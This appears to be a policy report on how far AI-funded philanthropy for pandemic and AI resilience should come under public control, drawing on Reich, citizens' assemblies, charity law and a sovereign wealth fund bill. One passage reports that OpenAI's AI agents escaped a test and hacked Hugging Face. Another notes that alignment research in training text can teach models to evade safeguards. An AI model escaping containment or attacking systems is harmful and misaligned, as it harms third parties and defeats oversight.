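Reich's main example is Andrew Carnegie's public libraries. Carnegie helped create more than 1,500 between 1911 and 1917, on condition that each town contributed public money, usually 10 per cent a year. The programme ended soon afterwards, and residents valued the libraries enough to demand that their towns take full responsibility for them. Because the towns had to commit money at the start, this example includes more public control than Reich's argument needs. A foundation could fund sewage testing in the same way, by asking the council to pay a tenth of the cost from the start and to decide after three years whether to continue.

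The discovery argument depends on several conditions, some of which Reich states and some of which follow from his reasoning. The public must already share the aim, because the experiment tests only how to achieve it. Governments and companies must be unlikely to try the project themselves. Someone must evaluate it properly and publish the result even if it fails, so that others can learn from it. An elected body must be free to decline to adopt the idea. Finally, a failed trial must end without lasting damage. Reich writes that failed innovations die, which is true of a reading programme but not of an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory.

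A donor can unintentionally take away the freedom to say no. If the foundation has hired everyone in the city who understands the sensors, and the council's own public health team has shrunk in the meantime, the council must either adopt the programme or have no testing.

Eric Beerbohm, a political theorist who finds force in the discovery argument, raises a related worry in Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*. He asks whether citizens have the right to hand some public goods to even a trustworthy private body, and whether a foundation that lasts forever will eventually displace the state. Reich also opposes perpetual foundations, but he thinks a limit of 100 years would be more than adequate, and such a limit would hardly constrain a donor working on AI.

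Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* for spreading experimentation among citizens rather than leaving it to the rich. One of her suggestions is public grants that any citizen could apply for, with winners chosen by jury or lottery. Reich replies that this differs little from existing public research agencies, which politicians can interfere with. When he wrote, the US Senate had recently passed a bill to end nearly all of one agency's funding for political science. His reply shows why it helps to have some money that politicians do not control, but not why a few people should own so much of it.

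It is also unclear how many foundations take the risks that would justify their freedom. Gara LaMarche, who spent more than 15 years at two of the largest, concluded that they tend to avoid risk. Reich says he does not know whether foundations do enough to earn their public subsidies. He warns that a foundation worried about its reputation will be less willing to fail, and the OpenAI Foundation has a company's reputation to consider as well as its own.

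### Acting before legislatures do

A donor who accepts all of Reich's conditions may still think that AI leaves no time for a long trial. In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) start from the "pacing problem", that technology tends to change faster than governments can regulate it. They want donors to set up an international body immediately to gather experts, help governments coordinate their rules and establish norms while slower diplomacy continues. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he is recommending a larger role for his own profession.

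The case for letting private donors act without a public mandate is stronger because delay also exposes people to risks they have not agreed to bear. If a legislature takes three years to fund an early-warning system for new diseases, someone who catches one in the second year might have avoided it had the system been in place.

A programme from May 2026 shows how quickly a private organisation can act. On 17 May, the World Health Organization declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola, a strain with no licensed vaccine, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. On 29 May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, a restricted AI model for life sciences. OpenAI would cover the cost for approved developers building tools such as outbreak detection systems. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz,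 2026) reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was already using the model in its work on faster vaccine development, including for this outbreak. OpenAI widened access to a research tool, but a working vaccine would still need years of work by others or a good deal of luck.

OpenAI told Buntz that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies. A briefing informs officials of a plan without requesting their approval or funding. The programme also offered the model to government bodies, and Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, chose to use it. Public bodies could therefore decide whether to take part, while OpenAI decided which outside developers to sponsor.

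Governments sometimes act quickly enough to take part. Britain is paying for part of the AI biosecurity laboratory that Stan describes. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, foundations joined governments and technology firms to launch Current AI, a $400 million foundation for AI in the public interest. Palfrey, whose foundation took part, thinks philanthropy at its best "values prudence over speed", which is nearly the opposite of the argument from urgency.

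Harris and Deb do not expect donors to stay in charge. They discuss Ted Turner's 1997 promise of $1 billion to the United Nations, made when the United States was withholding more than that in dues. The UN accepted the money but arranged for its own officials to govern its use. Harris and Deb suggest that donors could eventually give their proposed AI institution to the UN. An emergency may excuse a donor from asking for public approval before acting, but the excuse gets weaker with every year that the donor has had time to ask. Norms also become harder to change once companies and governments have organised their work around them.

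### Gifts that people can refuse

Foundations cannot tax people or arrest them. The economist Christopher Coyne, replying to Reich, regards creating a foundation as a form of consumption, since some rich people prefer expensive cars and others prefer to create public goods. Paul Brest writes in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates* that campaigning for policy change is a major way for citizens to exercise their rights to free speech and assembly. Those who dislike a donor can also refuse the money. In 1925 the University of Wisconsin's regents banned it from accepting donations from foundations.

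Reich answers Coyne by citing tax breaks for charitable giving, which cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011. He says anyone who thinks a foundation is like a car should want to abolish those tax breaks and charge sales tax on the foundation. This is a fair reply to Coyne, but it does not address the main difficulty. Carnegie and Rockefeller created their foundations before the tax breaks existed, and Reich himself says the very rich would still have enormous power without them.

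The more serious problem is that a gift can affect people who never had a chance to refuse it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check customers' orders for dangerous genetic sequences. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that two organisations, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using GPT-Rosalind for DNA screening. Suppose most suppliers eventually adopted one privately funded screening system. A biologist whose harmless order the system blocked would have to live with its rules, even though she had never accepted the gift. She might want suppliers to screen orders but still object to how a donor's experts had decided which ones to block.

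Donors can also affect what governments consider. Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to recommend ways for the US government to detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. Officials can ignore the recommendations. But Watney points out that major laws often follow a shock, when legislators use whatever ideas are ready. He wants donors to prepare good ideas in advance, because the alternatives include panic and rules written by industry. He is probably right that this would produce better laws, but it would also give donors a large say in their content.

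Even the recipient can find it difficult to refuse a donor's money. A charity that has used it to hire ten people can refuse the next grant only if it is prepared to dismiss them. Some foundations also insist on close involvement in a grantee's decisions, or even a seat on its board, and Reich agrees with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin that this can compromise the grantee's independence. In Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, Shiffrin welcomes foundations' ability to protect minority views but is wary of institutions that control important resources and avoid accountability.

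### When elected governments neglect the task

The virus testing that a foundation might pay for in one city already exists across much of the United States. Since 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national network of more than 1,300 sewage treatment sites serving 147 million people. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* reports that researchers in Oregon found measles in stored samples from about 10 weeks before the first reported cases. In January 2026, however, the Trump administration was proposing to cut the network's funding from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

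Other parts of the American system have also shrunk. Federal officials paused the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in June 2025. The following February, HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026) reported that staff at the main federal institute for infectious diseases had been told to remove those terms from its website. In Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm*, Erin Abramsohn, a former senior CDC official, says states and localities have lost $11.4 billion in pandemic response money since the start of 2025. That is one expert's figure, and not all of the money for responding to Covid would have helped people prepare for the next pandemic.

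Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said before his confirmation hearings that he wanted to move research away from infectious diseases and towards chronic ones. Voters had elected the president who chose him, and the Senate confirmed him. A donor who stepped in could reasonably say that the government had neglected a danger, but would find it harder to say that democracy had failed, because a policy can be mistaken and still have democratic authorisation. Beerbohm admits that his objection to private provision becomes much more complicated when a majority does not recognise something as a public good.

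Donors can sometimes help without overriding anyone by working with another public body. Colorado's sewage testing depends entirely on federal money that runs until 2029, and the state's health department is already discussing with state leaders what to do after that. A foundation could offer to share the cost, and the state could accept or refuse. A donor who ran the testing privately after both the federal and state governments had turned it down would need a much better justification.

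Some work may need to stay outside government permanently. A tester whose budget depends on ministers is badly placed to report that those ministers are using AI dangerously. Reich's discovery argument does not cover this case, because he expects the state to take over successful experiments. Independent private funding makes sense here, provided the tester does not depend just as heavily on AI companies.

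Private money cannot replace a state that withdraws altogether. The Gates Foundation raised its annual budget to a record $9 billion in 2026. Yet its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said in *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) that preventable child deaths had almost certainly risen in 2025 for the first time this century, mainly because governments had cut aid. A large AI donor could afford the $100 million a year missing from the proposed sewage testing budget. To restore the rest of the funding, supporters of pandemic preparedness will have to persuade voters and legislators.

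### Keeping mistakes fixable

Watney's essay doubts that anyone can write a master plan for AI, because even experts change their minds about what is safe. He recalls that two or three years ago, the consensus in AI safety was to include alignment research in models' training text so that they would learn what people wanted. The emerging view is to leave it out, because it can teach models how to evade safeguards. A law that required the earlier practice might now be doing harm.

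He would therefore invest in institutions, inside and outside government, that can adapt to new information, have the legitimacy and capacity to act on it, and keep mistakes fixable. He thinks the democratic process must settle conflicts over values, but that many other disagreements are about what AI will do, and society can hedge by preparing for several possibilities. He asks whether technical bodies could grow faster outside government, so that officials could "graft" them onto the bureaucracy later if necessary. He suggests that two or three organisations might pursue the same mission in different ways.

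This is the most persuasive version of the case, because it gives donors a reason to leave decisions open. But Watney does not explain how a donor-built institution would acquire the legitimacy he says it needs. A vote in Congress to take it over could provide that legitimacy, if Congress had a real alternative. Watney expects the field to run short of skilled people before it runs short of money, so a private tester that had already hired most of the experts could leave the government with little choice but to adopt it on the tester's terms. His suggestion of rival organisations would help, since officials could compare them.

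His division between values and forecasts is also less clear in practice. A donor choosing between defences against engineered pandemics and help for people who lose their jobs has to estimate how likely each danger is and judge how much each one matters.

### Starting, scaling and settling the rules

These arguments justify more freedom for a donor early in a project than later. A foundation needs no public mandate to pay a small team to develop DNA screening software and test it with two willing suppliers. The suppliers can withdraw, a failed trial does little damage, and the results would help a legislature that later wanted to regulate screening.

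The foundation needs a better justification to offer the software free to every supplier in the country. Competitors may close, and a public agency may abandon its plans to build an alternative, so the gift could reduce the variety that Reich values. An emergency, or a government that has long refused to act, could still justify the expansion. In that case the foundation should publish how often the software blocks harmless orders, support at least one competing system and agree on a date for a public body to decide what happens next. Reich, Watney, and Harris and Deb already recommend similar terms, and all of them want donors to be ambitious.

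None of these arguments entitles the foundation to decide which orders every supplier must refuse. That decision requires weighing public safety against researchers' freedom, the kind of conflict over values that Watney leaves to the democratic process. If the government fails to decide, the foundation may keep offering its software to suppliers who want it. But it should not persuade all the suppliers to adopt the same rules, because a researcher would then have nowhere else to buy DNA and no elected official to complain to.

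## The case for putting the money under public control

A foundation that publishes its error rates, supports a competitor and agrees to a date for public review still decides where its money goes. Some critics want the public to make that decision. They think consultation is too weak, because a donor can listen and then do what it had planned. In *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, the campaign group One Project cites experiments in public input that OpenAI paid for in 2023, whose results never became binding. Justin Rosenstein, an early product leader at Facebook, co-founded One Project.

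Under public control, the public's decision stands even if the donor dislikes it. A donor can arrange this by handing the choice to residents or a government, and a state can impose some control through charity law or taxes.

### Fifty residents and €25 million

Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress descended from the founder of the chemical company BASF, campaigns for higher taxes on people like herself. In 2024 she let 50 residents of Austria decide what to do with €25 million of her inheritance. They formed the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung (roughly, "Good Council for Redistribution"), a citizens' assembly chosen by lot to mirror the population.

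Haselmayer and Schindler (2024) report in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* that the members registered online in January and early February and gave details of their backgrounds. Among the 45 whose motives the researchers could compare by background, 20 had incomes in the lower half, ten came from abroad and seven had no more than compulsory schooling. Engelhorn moved the money into a trust account before the project started, which made it much harder for her to change her mind if she disliked the outcome.

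The council met on six weekends between 16 March and 9 June. Members first discussed how a society should distribute wealth, then used those ideas to decide who should get the money. Engelhorn's rules excluded unconstitutional or inhumane causes, profit-making projects and political parties, and left everything else to the members. Each member received €1,200 a weekend, while Austria's official climate assembly had paid €100. If all 50 came every time, their pay totalled €360,000, about 1.4 per cent of the sum they gave away.

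The pay mattered to 43 per cent of those who answered a survey before the first meeting. People with low incomes or little schooling mentioned it somewhat more often, though the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. One woman said she had looked forward mainly to free trips to Salzburg, and she might not have joined a council that paid nothing. She became interested in the distribution of wealth only as the meetings went on.

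The members divided the money among 77 organisations working on the environment, health, social problems, integration and education, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Assets of BASF heiress Engelhorn to be distributed to 77 organizations*. Each organisation received about €325,000 on average.

Engelhorn gave up the final decision, but she had already chosen the sum, the subject and the organisers, and the word "redistribution" in the council's name suggests what she hoped it would conclude. The council also had no connection to the political system, so it was free to spend the money but had no authority over the tax laws that Engelhorn most wanted to change. The Otto Brenner Stiftung, a German foundation that studied the press coverage, found that journalists often focused on Engelhorn herself and gave too little attention to inequality and public participation.

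The evidence about the members' experience is also limited. The council itself commissioned Haselmayer and Schindler's evaluation, and only 39 of the 50 members answered the final survey. Those who dropped out after the first survey were mostly men, and 89 per cent of them had said they were interested in politics, compared with 53 per cent of the others. The researchers warn that the results may not hold for the whole council. If the dropouts were unhappy with how the council worked, the final survey would not have recorded their views.

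An AI donor could copy the trust account and the lottery immediately. Choosing the projects would be harder, because residents can judge a homeless shelter more easily than a new method of detecting viruses. An assembly could instead divide a budget among work on pandemics, cyberattacks and harm to children, and let specialists choose the projects in each area. Residents would then decide how much each problem matters, a value judgment that a donor now makes alone.

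### An assembly for the whole world

One Project recommends a similar division of labour on a much larger scale. It proposes a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, in which citizens' assemblies would set goals and limits for AI, and a technical body that answers to them would write enforceable standards. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. GAIA would also help the public hold shares in AI companies and distribute the wealth that AI creates.

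The money would come from a share of the gains that AI brings to companies across the economy. Residents would decide how to spend it through participatory budgeting, in which people choose directly between uses of public money. One Project suggests defence against AI-enabled biological threats as one use. It says Porto Alegre in Brazil ran such a budget for three decades and allocated up to $160 million in a single year. That is more than the $130 million in resilience grants that the OpenAI Foundation was preparing in June 2026, so the size of the sums alone is not an obstacle. But residents would find it harder to judge spending on biological defence than on the street paving that people in Porto Alegre could see, because few could tell whether a pandemic warning system worked until a pandemic came.

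GAIA's decisions could bind companies only if governments enforced them. One Project suggests that democracies could do this through their control over the supply of advanced chips, along with existing regulation, lawsuits and public shareholdings. Governments would first have to agree to follow the assembly's decisions without being able to predict them.

Some of One Project's historical examples are weaker than it suggests. It describes the recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate as binding, but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. Haselmayer and Schindler note that politicians may not carry out an assembly's recommendations even when it has an official mandate. In Ireland, assemblies made recommendations on marriage and abortion, and voters then decided both questions in referendums. The Irish example therefore supports using assemblies to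 prepare a public decision, a more modest role than One Project has in mind.

*Strengthening trust in the democratic process*, an article about citizens' assemblies in Germany, mentions participants' disappointment and complaints that assemblies are "occupational therapy". It recommends giving each assembly a precise subject and naming a public body that must consider the assembly's advice and report what it did. One Project cites a poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set rules for AI, though those supporters may not want panels to control billions of dollars.

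### What attorneys general can enforce

Engelhorn chose to give up control. For donors who do not, the state already has charity law, which applies to the richest AI foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets and makes sure charities follow their founding documents. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, this means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

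OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, pressed it to change the plan and withheld their consent until they won further concessions in October 2025. The final terms confirmed the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

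The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI also lets his office check on the arrangement. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or a move out of California. The Attorney General can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. A San Francisco court decides disputes over the terms.

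These powers give the Foundation someone to answer to, but they protect its mission and assets and don't give the public a say over grants. None of the memorandum's 28 clauses covers how the Foundation chooses what to fund. Bonta could object if the directors used pandemic money to enrich investors, but not merely because they paid for masks when most Californians would have preferred vaccines.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, thinks the attorneys general settled for too little. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that before the agreement, the coalition had asked Bonta to have the nonprofit's non-commercial assets valued and moved to a separate charity. That charity's board would be chosen through a transparent process and would also monitor OpenAI's business. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked for an independent valuation before OpenAI sells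 shares to the public, and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance prevents conflicts of interest.

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two of the coalition's members, write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value for what it gave up. Jennings's office did hire a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction, but the office's announcement includes no valuation, so outsiders cannot check whether 26 per cent was a fair share.

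The coalition's other worry is that the same people govern the charity and the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board, which meets the agreement's minimum. A fully independent board would remove much of the conflict of interest but would not necessarily put the public in charge, because directors with no shares in OpenAI, even distinguished scientists, could still decide by themselves which dangers to address first.

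In November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over an attack in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

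The suit shows that an attorney general can make a deal with a company and still take it to court. It also raises doubts about how much he can learn through regular meetings, because his office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

California has its own reasons to go easy on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The memorandum also records OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state. An official in this position could come to serve the company he oversees, although the lawsuit against OpenAI is a sign of independence.

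### A public share in AI companies

Unlike charity law, taxes can reach wealth that its owners never dedicated to charity. The simplest version is an ordinary tax on AI fortunes, with revenue that a legislature would spend on resilience or anything else. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont also wants the public to own part of the AI companies. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would apply to businesses that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics.

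These companies would pay the tax in newly created shares. For the public to own half of a company, the company would have to give the Treasury as many new shares as already exist. Every existing owner's percentage would halve, so the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent would become 13 per cent. Each time the company later issued shares to anyone else, it would owe the public the same number again.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. One member would represent labour, another would represent public safety or national security, and three would have experience in managing large funds, AI or privacy. Members could not hold any financial interest in the companies, and could not work for any of them for five years after leaving the commission.

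The commission would vote the public's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those shares allow. The directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission could block company decisions that hurt Americans. Citizens could read a quarterly record of the commission's votes, but they would influence it through the politicians they elect, with no vote of their own and no assembly to advise it.

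The bill could greatly affect the OpenAI Foundation. It bars AI companies from sharing directors with any organisation that is not itself a large AI company. Read literally, this would end the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's, which EyesOnOpenAI complains about. The tax also applies to every class of share, which seems to include the special shares that let the Foundation appoint the company's directors. The Foundation and the commission would then each hold half of these shares, and the bill has no provision for disagreements between them.

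The bill would do less for preparedness. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value on direct payments and on a decent standard of living, including health care, education and housing. The list does not include AI resilience, although some pandemic defence could count as health care. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Shares produce cash only through dividends or sales, so the fund might struggle to pay this every year without selling part of its stake. The Foundation would also have about half as much wealth to give away.

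The annual payment would also give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow. Under Sanders's plan, the whole country would have the same conflict of interest as today's AI donors, though each person's share would be small. The commission would face this conflict directly, since it would have to promote both public safety and the companies' solvency.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues in *An End to AI Competition?* that companies would start competing for favour in the White House. It also warns that one shareholder with the same goals in every boardroom could lead rivals to coordinate. The bill forbids this, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill had a single sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American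 A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

### Paying together with a government

Joint funding does not require a new law. When OpenAI gave money to Britain's Alignment Project in February 2026, the government's AI Security Institute kept the final decision about which research to support.

The arrangement binds the donor only for the money it has already given. If OpenAI disliked the results, it could give nothing next time, and officials who hope for another gift know this. A ten-year commitment with no right to withdraw would reduce the pressure on them. Gifts other than cash also give officials less choice. For Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic offered credits and access to their models worth up to twice the government's cash, but the credits can only be used on the donors' own products, while officials can spend cash on whatever the laboratory needs.

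Donors could offer the same terms to a city. A foundation might match each dollar the council spends on virus testing and let the council choose the laboratory. This would still favour the projects donors like, because the council would get twice as much for its money on virus testing as on repairing its clinics. The foundation could avoid this by matching spending on public health in general.

### Speed, party politics and borders

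Public control is slower than private giving, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. The Guter Rat took five months from the opening of registration to its final meeting. The OpenAI Foundation announced its $25 billion commitment in October 2025 and was still finalising its resilience grants eight months later. An assembly working at the same pace as the Guter Rat could have divided that budget in the meantime without delaying any payments.

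Some public procedures are very slow. Jennings's review of OpenAI took just over a year, and an outbreak would spread before any such procedure finished. The public body could set aside an emergency reserve in advance, with rules about who may spend it and on what. Specialists could then act within hours and explain their decisions afterwards.

Party politics is a more serious difficulty. Sanders's office describes the lists of candidates for his commission as bipartisan, but the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. For five of the seven seats, they would have to consult the senior minority member of a committee, who would have no veto. The bill allows no more than four commissioners from one party, and the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. These protections would help if the courts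 upheld them, but a party that held the White House and both chambers could still fill the commission with people it liked.

A public fund for pandemic defence would face the same danger. Governments can lose interest quickly, as the Trump administration did when it proposed cutting the budget for sewage testing by four-fifths. Members of an assembly chosen by lot don't have to please a party or campaign donors, although whoever picks the question and the expert witnesses can influence them. A safer arrangement would be for a legislature to fix the budget for several years and an assembly to divide it. Testers that may need to criticise the government should keep some private funding.

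National control is also poorly suited to a global danger. Sanders's fund would pay Americans for a technology whose risks and raw material come from all over the world. Jennings legally represents all of humanity, but only voters in Delaware can replace her. One Project argues that a global assembly could manage without China, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency did not need Soviet agreement on every point. However, the Soviet Union was a founding member of that agency, which weakens the comparison.

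There are remedies besides a world assembly. When a project operates mainly in one country, that country's public bodies can control it. For work that crosses borders, an American foundation could give part of the money to health ministries or assemblies elsewhere and let them decide how to spend it. Dividing the money would duplicate some work, and some governments would waste their share or use it for repression. But a Kenyan would have a better chance of influencing a decision made in Nairobi than one made in San Francisco.

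The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has raised a different objection, that more participation in AI governance may not make it more democratic. The Guter Rat helps to show why. Its 50 members had far more say over the €25 million than other Austrians, who had not chosen them and could not vote them out. If a city's elected council controlled a health budget, handing that budget to 50 residents would reduce every other voter's say in how it was spent.

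The objection is weaker when the money belongs to a private foundation, because other voters already have no power over it. An assembly of residents, chosen by lot rather than invited, would at least open the decision to people outside the donor's circle. Where an elected body is willing and able to decide, Himmelreich's point is a reason to give the money to that body. It could still ask an assembly for advice, and voters could punish it for ignoring good advice.

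## The proposal to place a public representative in each project

Another proposal would let privately funded projects go ahead without a public vote, provided that someone answerable to the public works inside each project from the design stage onwards, with access to its plans and a defined power over its decisions. This is meant to cover choices made after the money has been allocated. A council that pays for virus testing, or an assembly that divides a foundation's budget, decides how much money goes to each problem, but usually neither is present months later when an engineer decides how strong a signal must be before the system raises an alarm.

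Under this proposal, the foundation could still choose sewage testing over air filters or stop funding the project. But the foundation and its grantee could no longer settle by themselves details such as which districts to test, who learns of an alarm first and how long the laboratory keeps samples. The project would have to consult the public representative, who could delay some of these decisions.

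### Published relatives

No published work appears to set out exactly this proposal. The closest is *The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission Report* (2025), by a commission that OpenAI asked in 2025 to advise on the future of its nonprofit, and whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. After three months of talks with more than 500 people and 100 organisations, the commission urged the company to begin with those most affected, "before the blueprints are developed and drawn". This supports a public presence from the design stage, but the report describes communities taking part in design, not one person with a seat and a set of powers.

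Other writers want the public to have a lasting place in AI governance as a whole. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI* asks how public voices will shape Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris, and calls for "embedded, democratic influence" to replace scattered experiments. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* would connect local deliberation to the global forums where governments discuss AI. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* argues that companies' voluntary experiments with public input are not enough. The proposal here would give the public a lasting place in individual grants. The details below on how to appoint, pay and empower a representative were worked out for this report, because these writers don't provide them.

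Representatives would start at the design stage because later input tends to change very little. For example, a representative who joins a virus-testing project after the contractor has installed the sensors can do little more than comment on the leaflets. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about an exercise in which Anthropic gathered rules for a chatbot from a sample of Americans. The rules influenced only parts of one stage of training, so the participants had to accept the rest of the system as it was. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites interviews with AI practitioners which suggest that companies usually ask the public for quick comments on narrow questions and seldom ask which problem to solve.

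### Appointment, pay and removal

A representative appointed by the foundation would in effect be its consultant, so a body outside the project and close to the people it affects should choose the representative. For testing in one city, the elected council is the obvious candidate, because voters can punish it for a bad appointment. A council that wants to avoid appointing a party loyalist could choose from a group of volunteers drawn by lot.

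If a council votes in public against having the project at all, the foundation should take that as a serious reason to stop. Some councils will not respond, but they shouldn't be able to block a project by leaving the seat empty. After three months of silence, a jury of residents could fill it. Projects that cross borders are more difficult, since no elected body covers everyone they affect. Several health ministries could each name a representative, but a repressive government might name someone who reports on its critics.

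Depending on the foundation for pay could compromise even a well-chosen representative. McIntire, in *Always Be Closing*, a polemical blog post about AI philanthropy, predicts that grant applicants will not dare to disagree with those who award the grants. He offers no cases, but the incentive is plain, and a representative who hoped to be rehired would feel it too. The foundation could pay the whole salary in advance into an account it cannot draw on, much as Marlene Engelhorn did with the money for her citizens' council. Limiting the representative to a single three-year term, and barring them for two years afterwards from working for the foundation, its grantee or the AI company behind the money, would remove most of the remaining temptation.

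Only the appointing body should be able to remove the representative, and it should do so by a public vote with published reasons. Grounds for removal should include taking bribes, leaking secrets and consistently misjudging what residents want, because a representative whom nobody can dismiss for the last of these is not answerable to residents. The foundation could complain to the council like anyone else.

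The cost of representatives makes it hard to take "in each project" literally. OpenAI's policy grants of August 2026, at about $71,000 each, were probably smaller than the cost of a full-time representative for a year. One person could cover several small grants and look closely at any that caused concern, but a citywide testing network would need someone full-time.

### Access and timing

Cohen and Suzor argue that the public can contest a company's decisions about AI only if power is divided and people can organise and get information that the company does not control. The same conditions make sense inside a project. Having a council appoint the representative divides power. The representative also needs to be able to meet residents' groups without the project's permission, and to have a small budget for an independent expert to check the staff's account of the technology.

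As a rule, the representative should see what the staff see, including budgets, draft designs, contracts, test results and records of failures. Some of this is dangerous to disclose, such as a list of the viruses that a sensor misses. The representative could read such material after passing a security check and under a duty not to disclose it. If the project still withheld something, it would have to record what and why, and an outside official with security clearance could inspect the record.

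Some evidence suggests that an AI organisation can give outsiders access. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit reports that it was given "unfettered access" to OpenAI's most senior AI researchers. But the commission's members were invited advisers who held conversations for three months, and a company can agree to that more easily than to years of access to documents that may embarrass it.

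The project should consult the representative before making any choice that is hard to reverse. For virus testing, these include selecting sites, signing a contract with a sole supplier, running the first live test, changing the alarm rule and closing the project. Two weeks' notice, with the options and the evidence for each, would give the representative time to ask residents what they think. Staff will sometimes forget to consult the representative, or decide that a choice is purely technical, so the representative also needs the right to put items on the agenda.

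### From observing to veto

The proposal is vague until it specifies what the representative can do when the project's director disagrees. The weakest option is an observer who reads the papers, attends the meetings and reports back to the council. That would still be more than the public had in 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants. But if the director dropped ten sites in poor districts to save money, an observer could only report the decision afterwards.

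A right to be consulted comes next, and many public bodies grant nothing more. The European Union's AI Act created an Advisory Forum to give officials technical expertise and advice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*, the European Commission announced the forum's 174 members on 1 June 2026, chosen from more than 700 applicants. Officials still make the decisions, which is reasonable when voters can indirectly punish them. At a private foundation, nobody can punish the people who ignore the advice. Cohen and Suzor quote Sherry Arnstein's 1969 complaint that those in charge keep the "right to judge the legitimacy or feasibility" of whatever participants recommend.

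Publishing a dissent makes it harder for a project to ignore the representative's advice. The representative would explain the disagreement in public without needing anyone's approval, and the project would have to publish its reply alongside. A dissent only works if people read it, and few will look on a foundation's website for one about sampling points. The charter should therefore require that each dissent go to the council, which could question the director about it at a public meeting.

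A power of delay would also let the representative suspend each decision once, for a fixed period such as 30 days. The council could use that time to bargain, offer its own money or ask a court to intervene. Emergencies would be exempt, since 30 days is a long time in an epidemic.

A veto gives the most protection to people whom a project might hurt, but it would give the representative more power than any single councillor has. It can also block changes that would make people safer. If staff wanted to make the alarms more sensitive during an outbreak, a representative who feared panic could veto the change and leave the city with the slower warning. If a representative has a veto at all, it should cover only a few clear cases, such as releasing data that could identify a household, and the council should be able to overturn it.

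Researchers have published broader scales of public influence over AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes "Democracy Levels", a set of milestones for organisations that want to make their decisions about AI more democratic, and *The Right to AI* (2025) sets out a four-tier model of citizen involvement. The scale here compares only what one person can do inside one project. A foundation could therefore rank high on a broader scale and low on this one if it let a citizens' assembly divide its whole budget but admitted no public representatives to its projects. The reverse could happen if it gave a representative a veto in every project but let its board alone decide which dangers to fund.

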